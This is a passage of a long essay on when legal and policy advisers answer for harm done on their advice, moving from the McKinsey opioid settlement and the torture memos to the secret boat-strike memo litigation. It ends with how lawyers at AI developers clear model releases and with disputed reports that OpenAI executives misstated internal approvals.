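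McKinsey avoided a trial by signing a five-year deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file charges but agree to drop them later if the company keeps its promises. McKinsey promised not to work on the marketing or sale of controlled substances during that time and to improve how it assesses risky clients. In a separate agreement with the health department's inspector general, it accepted that an independent expert will review the quality of a sample of its advice to some healthcare clients, including whether the advice would help a client break the law.

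We know a good deal about what happened because McKinsey agreed to a 71-page statement of facts. The agreement also shows that American prosecutors are willing to treat business advice as aiding and abetting. But no jury found that the advice met the legal definition, and no judge explained where aggressive sales advice becomes a crime, so the case is a warning to other consulting firms but sets little precedent. The Justice Department ended its announcement by saying that the details in the charges and the civil settlement were "merely allegations".

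A settlement is also weak evidence that the company would have lost. Suppose a company thinks it has a four in five chance of winning at trial, but a conviction would cost it $4 billion in fines and lost clients. Its expected loss from a trial is $800 million, so paying $650 million to settle is the better choice even though it would probably have won.

Prosecutors charged no individual for the advice. The federal prosecutor in western Virginia said the Justice Department was holding McKinsey and "one of its senior executives" criminally responsible for the advice, but the charge against that executive, Elling, was for destroying documents. A consultant could reasonably conclude that her firm may have to pay for her bad advice but that she risks prison only if she deletes the emails. This seems like the wrong lesson, since the advice did much more harm than the deletion.

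McKinsey also did much more than give a permissive opinion. It helped design the sales plan, promoted it to Purdue's owners and went on sales visits. If Purdue had designed the same campaign itself and asked a lawyer only whether it was legal, prosecutors would have had a much harder case against the lawyer.

### Lawsuits by outsiders

People harmed by a bad opinion can sometimes sue its author even if nobody has committed a crime, but this is difficult because they usually didn't hire her. In *Ultramares v. Touche*, a New York case from 1931, a lender relied on a balance sheet that accountants had certified for a company that turned out to be insolvent. The court refused to let the lender sue for mere carelessness, because accountants could then owe unlimited sums to an unlimited number of strangers. The lender could still sue for fraud if the accountants had no genuine belief in what they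 certified.

Later courts were more willing to hold advisers liable. In *Hedley Byrne v. Heller* (1963), Britain's highest court accepted that someone who takes responsibility for answering carefully can owe a duty to a person who relies on the answer. The bank still won because it had given its credit reference "without responsibility". In the United States, section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, covers information carelessly supplied for use in business. It limits liability mainly to the people or limited group whom the adviser meant to guide, or knew her client meant to guide.

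These rules mostly concern financial loss, and the hospital patients never read the memo. The families could cite section 311 of the same work, which covers careless information that leads to physical harm. It extends to third parties if the person who gave the information should have expected that someone's reliance on it would endanger them. Section 311 fits the risk analyst's report fairly well, but it fits counsel's memo less well because the memo was an opinion about a rule, and courts are reluctant to hold that lawyers owe duties to non-clients. The families would probably sue the company instead, since it made the release and has more money.

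Outsiders can also sue people who knowingly give substantial help to a wrongdoer. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued social media companies that the group had used for recruiting. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies knew in general that terrorists used their services but had not consciously taken part in the attack. It used similar reasoning in 2025 to reject Mexico's claim that American gun manufacturers had aided illegal sales to traffickers. Counsel's connection to the hackers is even weaker, since she knew nothing about them.

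### Comparing liability with blame

Legal liability and moral blame can occur together or separately:

| | Morally to blame | Not morally to blame |
|---|---|---|
| **Legally liable** | Benjamin, who certified that shares were exempt when he must have known they weren't | A partner in a traditional law firm who has to pay for a colleague's careless opinion |
| **Not legally liable** | The reckless counsel in the hospital case, who left her doubts out of the memo | The careful counsel who made a reasonable inquiry and was wrong anyway |

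If Smith is right about accomplice liability, the honest lawyer in his example is like the innocent partner, except that she could go to prison, while the partner only has to pay. Most people would think this much worse, because the public takes a conviction to mean that she did something wrong.

McKinsey is clearly to blame on the agreed facts, but it is less clear that a court would have found it guilty of aiding and abetting. Seago is probably slightly to blame for writing a $1 million cheque he couldn't cover, but the court was right not to call it fraud.

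The table also makes blame look simpler than it is. A court has to decide whether a defendant is guilty, while blame comes in degrees. The reckless counsel and the one who was certain the clause applied are not equally to blame, but neither is likely to be liable in the hospital case. The careful counsel owes the families an explanation, but a court may never ask her for it.

A memo that hides a serious doubt breaks the duty of candour, so professional discipline could in theory fill some of this gap. Smith explains that it often doesn't because disciplinary bodies depend mainly on complaints from clients, and a client who got the permission he wanted has no reason to complain. The other people most likely to know are the lawyer's colleagues, who are often her friends.

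### Why the law doesn't go further

Advisers who are to blame often escape liability because their state of mind is hard to prove. A prosecutor must usually convince a jury beyond reasonable doubt, and a lawyer can plausibly say, "I misread the clause." This is a good reason to demand strong evidence, but it doesn't explain why counsel would escape liability even if the evidence were perfect. Suppose investigators found an email in which she wrote, "There's a one in four chance this is wrong, but I'll leave that out." In most states she would still not be an accomplice to any crime, because she was only reckless.

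A better reason is the fear that liability will deter lawyers from giving useful advice. Suppose a lawyer charges $5,000 for an opinion, and even a careful opinion has a one in 5,000 chance of costing her $50 million. Her expected cost is $10,000, so on average she loses money by giving it. If the advice is worth $100,000 to the client, both still gain if she raises her fee to $15,000. But clients may not pay extra for advice that mainly benefits strangers, such as advice to drop a dangerous plan. No ordinary fee makes up for the risk of prison either. The fear is therefore more serious for criminal penalties than for damages, which a lawyer can also insure against.

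The effect of a liability rule also depends on what it punishes. A rule that punishes errors gives lawyers a reason to refuse difficult questions, because they can't avoid every error. They can protect themselves more easily under a rule that punishes hiding known doubts, since they only have to write the doubts down. But they might respond by putting the same warning in every memo, and the executive would then learn nothing from it. Courts could partly address this by asking whether the warning was specific enough to affect a decision.

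Kadish examines the same fear about accomplices in general. The English legal scholar Glanville Williams had objected that a taxi driver could become a criminal merely by suspecting that his passenger was on his way to commit a crime. Kadish replies that suspicion alone isn't recklessness, which the American Law Institute's Model Penal Code defines as consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk in a way that grossly departs from how a law-abiding person would behave. He adds that lawmakers could limit liability to serious crimes and to help that made a substantial difference. People already drive cars and run factories under the threat of punishment for harm they recklessly cause. He concludes that fear of disrupting ordinary life isn't enough to rule out punishing reckless helpers.

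The US has had a rule of this kind since 2010, when the Securities and Exchange Commission gained the power to sue people who recklessly, not just knowingly, give substantial help to someone breaking the main law on share trading. Lawyers still advise on share sales, which makes the more alarming predictions harder to believe. It doesn't prove that the rule has done no harm, since nobody can easily count the opinions that lawyers decided not to write.

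Confidentiality is a different kind of obstacle, because courts usually can't force lawyers to reveal their advice, so the families might never learn that the memo existed. But this protection belongs to the client, who can give it up, and it doesn't cover advice that a client uses to commit a crime or fraud. Although confidentiality often keeps outsiders from discovering bad advice, it doesn't make the advice any better or excuse the lawyer who gave it.

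Kadish thinks the strongest motive behind the law is an ethic of individualism. English and American judges have long assumed that people aren't responsible for what others do, except in limited circumstances. This assumption underlies the autonomy doctrine, and Kadish calls it deeply ingrained but "normatively problematic". If he is right, we can't infer from the law's leniency towards reckless advisers whether they are to blame, because that leniency rests on the assumption that Blomberg and Gardner dispute.

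Kadish still doesn't recommend a general crime of reckless assistance. He thinks Americans already use criminal law too much, often badly, and would prefer narrow laws for the clearest cases. Legislators could apply the same approach to advisers by making it an offence to conceal a known doubt when writing a safety opinion that a regulator requires. This would cover very few lawyers, and they could easily comply. It would not cover a lawyer who sincerely convinced herself of the convenient answer, and it is probably right that she should face criticism rather than legal penalties.

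### "It's legal"

An adviser's client may treat the absence of liability as proof that an act is acceptable. That inference is especially bad when the act is new and unregulated.

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company, an American drug manufacturer, sold a liquid medicine for infections, made by dissolving the drug in a poisonous chemical. It had not tested the mixture for safety, because no federal law required it to. More than a hundred people died, many of them children. The government could prosecute the company only for misbranding, because it had called the product an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol. Federal prosecutors might have had no case if the company had called it a "solution".

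If the company had asked a lawyer beforehand whether it could sell the medicine without safety tests, she could truthfully have said yes. But she would have said the same about a harmless medicine, because the law was the same for both, so the company could have learned nothing from her opinion about whether the medicine would kill people. Similarly, a lawyer who reports that no statute covers a new technology may be correct and useful, but she would give the same answer however dangerous the technology was, so her answer doesn't show that the danger is small.

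Wendel's argument for fidelity to law doesn't help the client here either. He argues that law has authority because it settles disagreements, but legislators who have never considered an act haven't settled any disagreement about it.

A client can act wrongly without breaking the law. A man who breaks a promise to visit his dying father does wrong, and his lawyer's confirmation that he broke no law doesn't excuse him. Defenders of the client might answer that in a free country people may do whatever the law doesn't forbid. This is a good principle for limiting what the state may punish, because it would be unfair to jail someone under a rule that didn't exist when she acted, but it doesn't determine whether she acted wrongly.

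Sometimes no law covers an activity because legislators studied it and decided that the risks were tolerable. Their decision is some evidence that the activity is acceptable, although they may have been badly informed or under pressure from the industry. A careful adviser can find out whether anyone in authority has assessed the risk. If nobody has, she can tell the client, who might otherwise assume from the absence of a rule that someone had approved it.

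Massengill's owner denied that his company bore any responsibility for the deaths. Under the law at the time he was nearly right, so in 1938 Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them.

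## Who answers when a legal opinion protects those who act on it?

Suppose releasing the model without the extra safeguards had been a crime, and a prosecutor charged the executive. She would probably produce counsel's memo and say a lawyer had told her the release was allowed. If this reliance defence succeeds, and counsel also escapes liability because she believed her own memo and released nothing herself, nobody answers for the deaths.

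### What a private client has to prove

American courts don't treat a lawyer's advice as a general excuse. In the 1940s William Hopkins, a Maryland minister who performed weddings, asked the local prosecutor whether he could put up signs with his name on them, because state law banned signs meant to attract couples who wanted to marry. The prosecutor said the signs would be legal, but a court convicted Hopkins anyway. Maryland's highest court upheld the conviction in 1949, reasoning that a lawyer's advice would otherwise outrank the law.

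Legal advice protects a client most when a crime requires her to know that she is breaking the law, as many tax offences do. A client who honestly believed her lawyer's advice that her conduct was legal lacked that knowledge, so she didn't commit the crime. Courts generally look for evidence that she asked before she acted, told the lawyer every important fact, believed the answer in good faith, and did only what the lawyer had approved. If the executive had kept the results of the hacking tests from counsel, the memo would give her very little protection.

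In many settings, the executive's reliance on her lawyer must also be reasonable. In *United States v. Boyle* (1985), an executor had to pay a penalty because his lawyer forgot to file a tax return on time. The Supreme Court reasoned that people can reasonably trust a lawyer about whether they owe tax, but that nobody needs a lawyer to keep track of a deadline. The executive could say she needed a lawyer to interpret the clause, but she could see without legal advice that criminals would be able to press a button.

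A private client who uses the defence also has to give up her confidentiality, which exposes her adviser to scrutiny. Paul Bilzerian, an investor charged with securities fraud, wanted to testify that he had thought his transactions were legal, without revealing what his lawyers had told him. In 1991 the Second Circuit refused to let him testify on those terms. If the executive tells a jury that she relied on counsel, prosecutors can read the memo and the emails around it, and ask whether counsel warned her orally.

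### Why an official opinion protects more

A government that tells people an act is legal has a harder time punishing them for it. In *Raley v. Ohio* (1959), members of a state commission told witnesses that they could refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them. Ohio law gave the witnesses no such right, and the state prosecuted them for refusing. The Supreme Court threw out most of the convictions because the state had committed a kind of entrapment. Lawyers now call this defense entrapment by estoppel, and it can protect a defendant even if the crime doesn't require her to know the law. It might have helped Hopkins if he had put up his signs a few decades later.

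Opinions of the Office of Legal Counsel protect people even more strongly. Jack Goldsmith, the former head of the office, compares them to an advance pardon in his Executive Functions essay and gives three reasons for their force. First, the president can decide what the law is for the executive branch, and exercises that power through the attorney general, who delegates it to the office. Second, under the doctrine of entrapment by estoppel, it is unfair to prosecute anyone who reasonably relied on an opinion. Third, each administration's Justice Department has a reason to respect its predecessor's opinions, because officials would stop trusting any opinion if the next administration could ignore it.

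Goldsmith thinks that, for this last reason, courts will rarely have to decide how far the protection goes. In 2024 a government lawyer, Michael Dreeben, told the Supreme Court that collusion between the adviser and the person advised might defeat the protection, but he didn't think such collusion was a realistic possibility. A prosecutor would have to bring such a case before a court could rule on it.

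The protection doesn't bind foreign courts, and it covers only what the lawyers approved. Goldsmith doubts that the custom of respecting earlier opinions will fully survive the current Trump administration, although he expects the president to issue many pardons before leaving office. Even without the custom, Goldsmith thinks prosecutors would struggle to convict people who had relied on an opinion.

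### The interrogation memos

In 2002 the CIA wanted to use harsh methods on Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner it believed to be a senior member of al-Qaeda. A federal statute made torture abroad a crime, so the agency asked the Office of Legal Counsel what it could legally do. On 1 August Jay Bybee signed two memos that John Yoo had helped write.

In the general memo, the lawyers concluded that physical pain was torture only if it was as intense as the pain of a serious injury, such as organ failure or death. Mental harm had to last for months or years, and the interrogator had to specifically intend the suffering. They added that the statute might be unconstitutional if it interfered with the president's conduct of a war, and that an interrogator who broke it might be able to plead necessity or self-defence. In the other memo, they approved ten techniques for use on Abu Zubaydah. One was waterboarding,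 in which interrogators pour water over a cloth on a prisoner's face so that he feels he is drowning.

The legal opinion discussed the president's wartime powers without mentioning *Youngstown*, the leading case on what a president may do when Congress has said no. In that 1952 case, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. The opinion took its language about organ failure from a statute on health benefits, which used it to define a medical emergency. Critics also point out that the opinion omitted the Justice Department's successful 1983 prosecution of a Texas sheriff for using a form of water torture to get confessions.

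Goldsmith withdrew the general memo in 2004, when he ran the office. His successor issued a replacement memo that criticised the original's definition of torture but left the approval of the techniques in place.

The Justice Department's Office of Professional Responsibility, which investigates misconduct by the department's lawyers, found in 2009 that Yoo had intentionally failed to give thorough, objective and candid advice, and that Bybee had done so recklessly. It wanted to refer both men to their state bars. David Margolis, a senior career official, overruled it in January 2010. He thought the investigators hadn't identified a clear standard that bound the two men when they wrote the memos, and he believed Yoo sincerely held his extreme views about presidential power. He found that both had shown poor judgment, which wasn't misconduct, so he made no referral. He called Yoo's case a close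 question and said he wasn't endorsing the memos.

José Padilla, an American citizen whom the military had held as an enemy combatant for more than three years, sued Yoo. He said that his jailers had isolated him, deprived him of sleep and forced him into painful positions, and that Yoo's advice had made this possible. He and his mother asked for one dollar in damages. In 2009 a trial judge let *Padilla v. Yoo* proceed, reasoning that government lawyers, like other officials, are responsible for the foreseeable consequences of their actions.

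The Ninth Circuit dismissed the suit in 2012. American officials are immune from such claims unless they violated a right that was clearly established at the time, and the judges held that Padilla's rights were not clearly established between 2001 and 2003. They didn't rule that legal advice can never make a lawyer liable. But officials go to the Office of Legal Counsel with questions that no court has answered, so this immunity will often protect its lawyers.

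Congress gave the interrogators their own protection in 2005, with a law that made reliance on a lawyer's advice an important factor in their defence. Eric Holder had called the CIA programme unlawful before he became President Obama's first attorney general. As Goldsmith recounts, he then promised not to prosecute anyone who had acted in good faith within the office's guidance. A prosecutor examined about a hundred cases in which interrogators might have exceeded the guidance, and in 2012 closed the last two, both involving prisoners who had died, without charges.

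### How the gap opens

There is no reason to punish anyone when a careful lawyer makes a reasonable mistake and a careful client believes her. The lack of accountability is more troubling when the opinion is bad. It arises because the person who acted has to show that relying on the opinion was reasonable, while the adviser often has to show only that he believed it. An interrogator can't be expected to notice that a memo omits *Youngstown*, and Margolis accepted that Yoo believed what he wrote. The interrogator and Yoo therefore each have a defense, and no one is held responsible for the omission.

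The senior officials who ordered the interrogations could also cite their lawyers' approval. However, an official who wants a particular answer, chooses whom to ask and decides which facts to supply hasn't relied on the lawyer as a junior interrogator has. The official has more power over the opinion and should get less protection from it.

Jens David Ohlin, a criminal law scholar, argued in *The Torture Lawyers* (2010) that the lawyers who wrote the memos were accomplices to torture, even if the interrogators had a good excuse. His argument depends on the difference between a justification, which would also clear anyone who helped the interrogators, and an excuse, which would clear only the interrogators themselves. A child who steals a car has an excuse because of his age, but the adult who gave him the tools doesn't. Similarly, the interrogators may be excused because they trusted their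 lawyers, but that trust can hardly excuse the lawyers.

This seems right as an account of blame. A conviction would be much harder, because a prosecutor would have to prove the state of mind required for accomplice liability, and Yoo could argue that he sincerely believed his advice, as Margolis concluded he did. The department would also have to prosecute its own former lawyers for advice it had once treated as binding.

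### The opinion on the boat strikes

The opinion on strikes against suspected drug boats, which reportedly protects the troops from prosecution, raises the same problem, but the public can't read it. Techdirt's *DOJ Memo Says It Won't Prosecute US Troops* quotes a Washington Post report that the opinion was "drafted in July" 2025. It seems to have reached its final form after the killing began.

In *Opinion & Order*, Engelmayer (2026), the federal judge hearing a lawsuit over the memo, recounts that President Trump authorised force against foreign criminal groups on 25 July. On 5 August, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the military to carry out strikes, reportedly without requiring it to identify anyone on board. The first strike followed on 2 September, and the office issued the memo three days later.

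These accounts are compatible, since a draft from July could have become a final memo in September. Ryan Watzel, a senior lawyer at the office, says in a sworn statement that its lawyers discussed the advice with White House, National Security Council and agency lawyers at a meeting several weeks before they finished the memo (*Declaration of Ryan Watzel*, 2026).

Nobody can rely on advice before receiving it, so those who carried out the first strike can't have relied on the finished memo. They may have relied on earlier advice, but the meeting was for lawyers, and outsiders don't know what anyone told the commanders. In that attack, the military also launched a second strike that killed two survivors clinging to the wreckage, according to Truthout's *Trump Judicial Nominee at Center of GOP Drama*. Holder's promise covered only people who had stayed within the office's guidance, so it matters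 whether the lawyers' advice covered shipwrecked men, which the public doesn't know.

The strikes have continued, and the Drug Policy Alliance, an advocacy group that Truthout cites, counts at least 244 deaths.

### The government's position and the lawsuit

The government says the strikes comply with the laws of armed conflict. A Justice Department spokesperson told Reuters that the orders were therefore lawful, and that troops can't be prosecuted for following lawful orders. On this view, the troops don't need an excuse, because they have done nothing wrong. The argument is valid, but its conclusion depends on whether the orders were lawful. The government hasn't released its main analysis of that question.

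The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Constitutional Rights sued for the memo in December 2025. In his statement, Watzel argues that officials won't be candid with lawyers if the public may read the advice, and that they may ask for vaguer oral advice or not ask at all. He adds that the office doesn't make policy and that its clients decide what to do, which is again the defence of the intervening choice.

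On 30 September 2026 Engelmayer ruled that the government couldn't use the ordinary protections for legal advice and internal deliberation, because it had treated the memo as its "working law". The ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale* (2026) quotes his finding that the Defense Department had treated the memo as its effective law and policy on the strikes. He was applying a rule about public records, so he didn't decide whether the authors are responsible for the deaths. But his finding makes it harder for them to say that they merely offered one view for others to weigh, since writing a memo that a department follows as law is quite close to making law.

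The government may still win. Engelmayer accepted that a separate protection for advice to the president could cover the memo, unless officials had circulated it too widely for other purposes. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) told the court that only four physical copies exist and that it strictly controls access to them. Engelmayer ordered the government to tell him privately who had seen the memo and why. The government asked him to reconsider, and on 27 October he refused, calling its arguments baseless.

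The government filed another statement from Watzel on 10 November. The judge issued an order about it a week later, and the government replied on 18 November, according to the list of filings in the ACLU's *FOIA Case Seeking the Trump Administration’s Legal Justification for Deadly Boat Strikes*. CBS News' *Justice Department withholds memo on Qatari-donated Air Force One, invoking presidential privilege*, an article about a similar dispute, reported in November that the judge was still considering the claim about advice to the president. The memo is still secret.

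The troops may therefore be in a better position than Bilzerian, who had to reveal his lawyers' advice if he wanted to use it. They won't have to reveal anything if no prosecutor charges them, and the expectation that the opinion protects them makes a charge less likely.

### What outsiders can and can't judge

Members of Congress have been able to read the memo since November 2025. The ACLU quotes one senator as saying the memo "would not constrain any use of force anywhere in the world". He may be right, but the public can't read the memo to check.

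The public can read part of an opinion that the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) wrote in December 2025 on the plan to seize Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela. Maurer (2026) attacks this opinion, not the one on the boats, in *This OLC Opinion Is ‘Bullshit’*. He takes the word from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who held that a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true, while a liar tries to hide the truth. Maurer's main evidence is that the office repeatedly cites its own earlier opinions to support its crucial claims. For example, it relies on its opinions about Libya in 2011 and Syria in 2018 to show that the president may use force without Congress's approval, and doesn't discuss the text of the Constitution. Its lawyers also signed the opinion a day after a briefing on important facts.

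Judges also cite earlier decisions, but only after hearing from the other side. If the office makes a mistake in one opinion and cites it in the next three, the claim appears to have four authorities behind it instead of one. Still, Maurer can't show that the authors didn't care about the truth. Under the office's own guidance, its lawyers are supposed to give past opinions great weight, and people in a hurry often cite whatever is at hand. He also credits the authors with admitting some gaps, such as intelligence agencies' trouble confirming reports that Maduro personally ran a drug cartel.

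The Maduro opinion may show some of the reasoning about the boats. It claims that people carrying drugs by boat in an armed conflict are taking a direct part in the fighting because drug money sustains the war. Maurer cites two experts on the law of war who object that, by this standard, an enemy could target American civilians who work in arms factories. But outsiders shouldn't assume that the boat memo contains the same argument or the same flaws.

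While the memo is secret, outsiders can't tell whether the lawyers who wrote it mentioned the strongest arguments against the strikes, whether they recorded their own doubts, or what they assumed about the people on the boats. Watzel says the National Security Council's staff or other officials supplied the facts, which the lawyers attached to the memo. If those facts were wrong, the lawyers can say they were only told to assume them, and the officials can say the lawyers cleared the strikes. A private client who misinformed her lawyer, by contrast, could not defend herself by saying she had relied on the lawyer's advice.

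Accounts differ on who signed the memo. A watchdog group filed a complaint on 18 November alleging that T. Elliot Gaiser, who heads the office, signed it, and asking for him to be investigated. Watzel said in a statement that a deputy signed it. Gaiser was in charge either way, but it is hard to settle who should answer for an opinion without knowing who wrote it.

### Lawyers who rely on other lawyers

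Military lawyers are also in a difficult position because they are expected to give commanders independent advice on questions that more senior lawyers have already decided. Just Security's *Professional Responsibility and the Boat Strikes* cites reports that the senior lawyer at the command responsible for the region had doubts about the strikes, and that officials removed government lawyers who raised concerns. An anonymous official denied that anyone on the relevant legal panel had dissented.

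Under Army rules, a junior lawyer doesn't commit misconduct if she follows a superior's reasonable answer to an arguable question of professional duty. She can therefore rely on a memo from Washington, just as the pilot can rely on the commander and the commander on his lawyer. But she can hardly judge whether the answer is reasonable if nobody lets her read the reasons. The article argues that she should at least ask for them and put her own view in writing. If she stays on the planning staff of an illegal operation, she could in theory become an accomplice.

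### Is the protection worth having?

Goldsmith's main argument for the protection is that without it, officials would stop asking for legal advice. Suppose, using invented numbers, that officials consider 100 doubtful plans a year, of which 30 are illegal, and carry out every plan the lawyers don't stop. If an opinion protects them, they ask about all the plans, and the lawyers stop 20 of the illegal ones. Without that protection, they ask about only half the plans, including 15 illegal ones. The lawyers stop 10 of those, so 20 illegal plans go ahead instead of 10. Protecting some wrongdoers could therefore reduce the amount of wrongdoing.

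Now suppose the lawyers would stop only two of the 30 illegal plans. Then 28 go ahead if officials are protected and 29 if they aren't. The protection prevents one illegal act and shields the people who commit the other 28. If the fear of prison would have stopped even two of those plans, the protection does more harm than good. The argument for protecting officials therefore works only if their lawyers are willing to say no, so it can't also justify leaving careless lawyers alone.

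An adviser whose legal opinion protects those who act on it arguably takes on more responsibility than one who only informs them. She removes a threat of legal consequences that might have stopped the decision-maker, and she makes it harder for victims to hold anyone else to account. She should therefore expect more scrutiny of her own part.

A government lawyer whose opinion protects those who act on it should bear more responsibility, but that doesn't have to mean more blame. She could object that she didn't ask for the power to protect them. An honest opinion also protects people as much as a dishonest one, so it would be unfair to treat her as a wrongdoer whenever she says yes. A bus driver has more reason to check the brakes than someone driving alone, though this doesn't make him a worse person. Similarly, the lawyer should have to look harder for contrary authority, state her doubts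 and explain herself afterwards. If she does all this and is still wrong, nobody should punish her.

As with private lawyers, disciplining government lawyers for leaving out a leading case or hiding a serious doubt would do less harm than punishing them for mistakes. Margolis could say that the standards were unclear in 2002, but that is harder to say now. In 2004 a group of former lawyers from the office published principles requiring accurate and honest advice even when it frustrates the president, and the office's own 2010 guidance is still on its website.

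The adviser should also have to explain her opinion in public where possible. Watzel's worry about candour is reasonable, since a lawyer who expects her memo to be published may write less of what she thinks. But the office published a redacted version of the Maduro opinion ten days after the operation and released its opinions on Libya and Syria fairly quickly, so it would have to explain why its opinion on the boats should be treated so differently. It can black out sources and military plans without hiding the legal argument.

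Senators may get the memo before the courts decide. President Trump has nominated Gaiser to be a federal judge, and Talking Points Memo's *Why This Trump Lame-Duck Judicial Nomination Could be a Self-Own* cites a 2014 precedent. President Obama had nominated David Barron, who wrote both the 2010 guidance and a secret memo justifying a drone strike on an American citizen in Yemen. Senators demanded the memo, and the administration gave it to them just before the vote. They had no such chance with Bybee, because the Senate confirmed him to a federal appeals court in 2003, more than a year before the public learned what he had signed.

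## What do an AI developer's lawyers and policy staff answer for when they clear a release?

A company lawyer can't protect people from prosecution as the Office of Legal Counsel can. But when an AI developer wants to release a model, its own staff's opinions may be the closest thing to an official ruling. *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, urged American lawmakers in June 2026 to reject government approval of models before release and to pay for government testing instead. Without such approval, most of the people who clear a model work for the company that wants to sell it.

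### How a company clears a release

Release procedures differ, but in a typical one, a testing team finds out what the model can do, for example by giving it hacking problems, and checks how easily users can get round its safeguards. Risk analysts compare the results with the limits in the company's safety framework and write a report. An internal safety body, usually a committee of senior staff, reads the report and either supports the release or asks for more work. Lawyers check the plan against statutes, contracts and the company's public promises, while policy staff consider how it fits the company's other rules and how regulators will react. An executive then decides whether to release the model.

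OpenAI's internal safety body in 2023 was the Deployment Safety Board. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes it as a joint committee with Microsoft, a major investor.

People shorten the findings at each step. The testers may write 200 pages and the analysts 20, and the executive may hear only that "legal is fine with it". The conditions attached to an opinion are probably dropped first. Suppose counsel in the hospital case had written that the clause didn't apply "provided that users make a real choice at every stage". That would have been a fairly good opinion, but a hurried summary that left out that condition would have turned it into the bad memo she actually wrote.

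### Lawful, allowed and wise

An executive may ask counsel whether a release is lawful, whether the company's framework allows it, or whether it is wise. Counsel can answer the first question by reading statutes and cases. To say whether the framework allows the release, she also has to know what its drafters were worried about and what the testers found. Legal research can't settle whether the release is wise, because that judgment requires weighing the benefits against the harm the release may do, including to people who never use the model.

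Lawyers review a release for legal trouble, but a product can be deadly and still break almost no law, as Massengill's medicine showed. People still treat "it's lawful" as if it meant "it's wise". Legal review often comes after the company has chosen a launch date, so counsel's approval may be the last thing anyone hears before the decision. Colleagues also know that lawyers are cautious, so they assume that a plan the lawyers cleared must be pretty safe.

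A safety framework makes the confusion worse because the people who wrote it did think about safety. But they could only include the dangers they thought of at the time, so a model can meet every condition in a two-year-old framework and still be able to do something nobody thought to test for.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Counsel therefore has a reason to take the framework seriously, but unfortunately also a reason to read it narrowly, because admitting that the company broke its own rule may now mean admitting that it broke the law.

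A company that interprets its own framework is applying a rule that it wrote and has to obey, and it is usually the only judge. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, because that party could have been clearer. The same approach seems fair for a framework that the public can read but had no part in writing, although the case for more permissive readings has some merit. Defenders of those readings can say that the company deserves the benefit of the doubt, since it made most of these promises voluntarily and will make vaguer ones if critics attack every interpretation.

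The timing of a permissive reading also matters. Suppose the company in the hospital case had announced in January that pressing a confirmation button counts as human direction, and finished a model that relied on this in June. Customers and critics would have had five months to object. If counsel instead first adopts this reading in the week before the launch, the launch probably strongly influenced it.

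Counsel could prevent some of this confusion by writing down which question she has answered and who is answering the others. For example, she could say that her memo covers only the wording of the clause, and that she knows of nobody who has checked whether criminals could press the button. If she knows the executive will take her legal answer as approval of the launch and doesn't correct him, she is partly responsible for the misunderstanding.

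### The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

In 2023 OpenAI's executives disagreed about what the company's lawyers had cleared. The dispute became public through a lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit business, brought by Elon Musk, a co-founder who now runs a competitor. On 6 May 2026 the court watched recorded testimony from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer.

Murati testified that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go through the Deployment Safety Board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*). When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). She said she checked with Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, whose version didn't match Altman's, and that the model did go through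 the review.

The model was apparently GPT-4 Turbo. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, sent the independent directors a 52-page memo about Altman before the board briefly fired him in November 2023. One section was titled "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB" (the safety board).

The memo isn't independent support for Murati. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, Sutskever says that all the screenshots in that section of the memo came from Murati and that he believed what she told him. He never spoke to Kwon about it. He didn't know whether the model had gone through the board, and he had come to realise that he also didn't know whether Altman had wanted it to.

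The public evidence therefore rests largely on Murati. She accused Altman of undermining her. But according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), she also testified that she had wanted him to remain chief executive, so she doesn't seem to have been trying to get rid of him.

Altman's reported answers were general and don't show what Kwon had said to him. Musk's lawyer asked whether Altman was completely trustworthy, and Altman said he thought so. He later called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", according to The Mendocino Voice. The Daily Journal reported that he also said he typically tells the truth but has told the occasional lie. Tech Brew's *Altman's day in court* reports that his lawyers complained in a brief about how Musk's lawyer had questioned him.

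There could be an innocent explanation. Perhaps Altman asked Kwon whether any law required the review, Kwon said no, and Altman told Murati that legal didn't think they needed it. An answer about the law would then have become an answer about the company's own procedure. Nothing public shows that this happened, and Murati evidently doesn't think it did. But honest people in a hurry could easily make this mistake, so a company needs a procedure that catches it, whether or not it is deliberate.

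Others at OpenAI have also described overstated approvals. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that the joint safety committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" improvements to GPT-4, but board member Helen Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

A New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *OpenAI #16*, describes a dispute about Altman's plan for a huge chip company. Altman insisted at a meeting that the safety teams had been "looped in". Jan Leike, who led safety research at OpenAI, sent him a message urging him not to suggest falsely that they had approved the plan. Anyone who received an email about a plan has been "looped in", so a speaker can use the phrase to imply an approval he never got.

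### The duty to correct a misreported opinion

If a manager claims that counsel cleared a release when she didn't, she isn't responsible for his claim, but she becomes partly responsible once she hears about it and says nothing. Her colleagues are relying on her authority, and she can correct the claim with a short email. She is best placed to do this because she knows what she said, while a colleague who doubts the manager can only voice a suspicion.

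The lawyer has to correct the people who heard the false version, not only the person who spread it. If the chief executive spread it, the lawyer may have to tell the board, even though this might end her career there, because her client is the company, not its chief executive.

The duty continues after the release. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can still add safeguards or withdraw the model, so a late correction can prevent a lot of harm.

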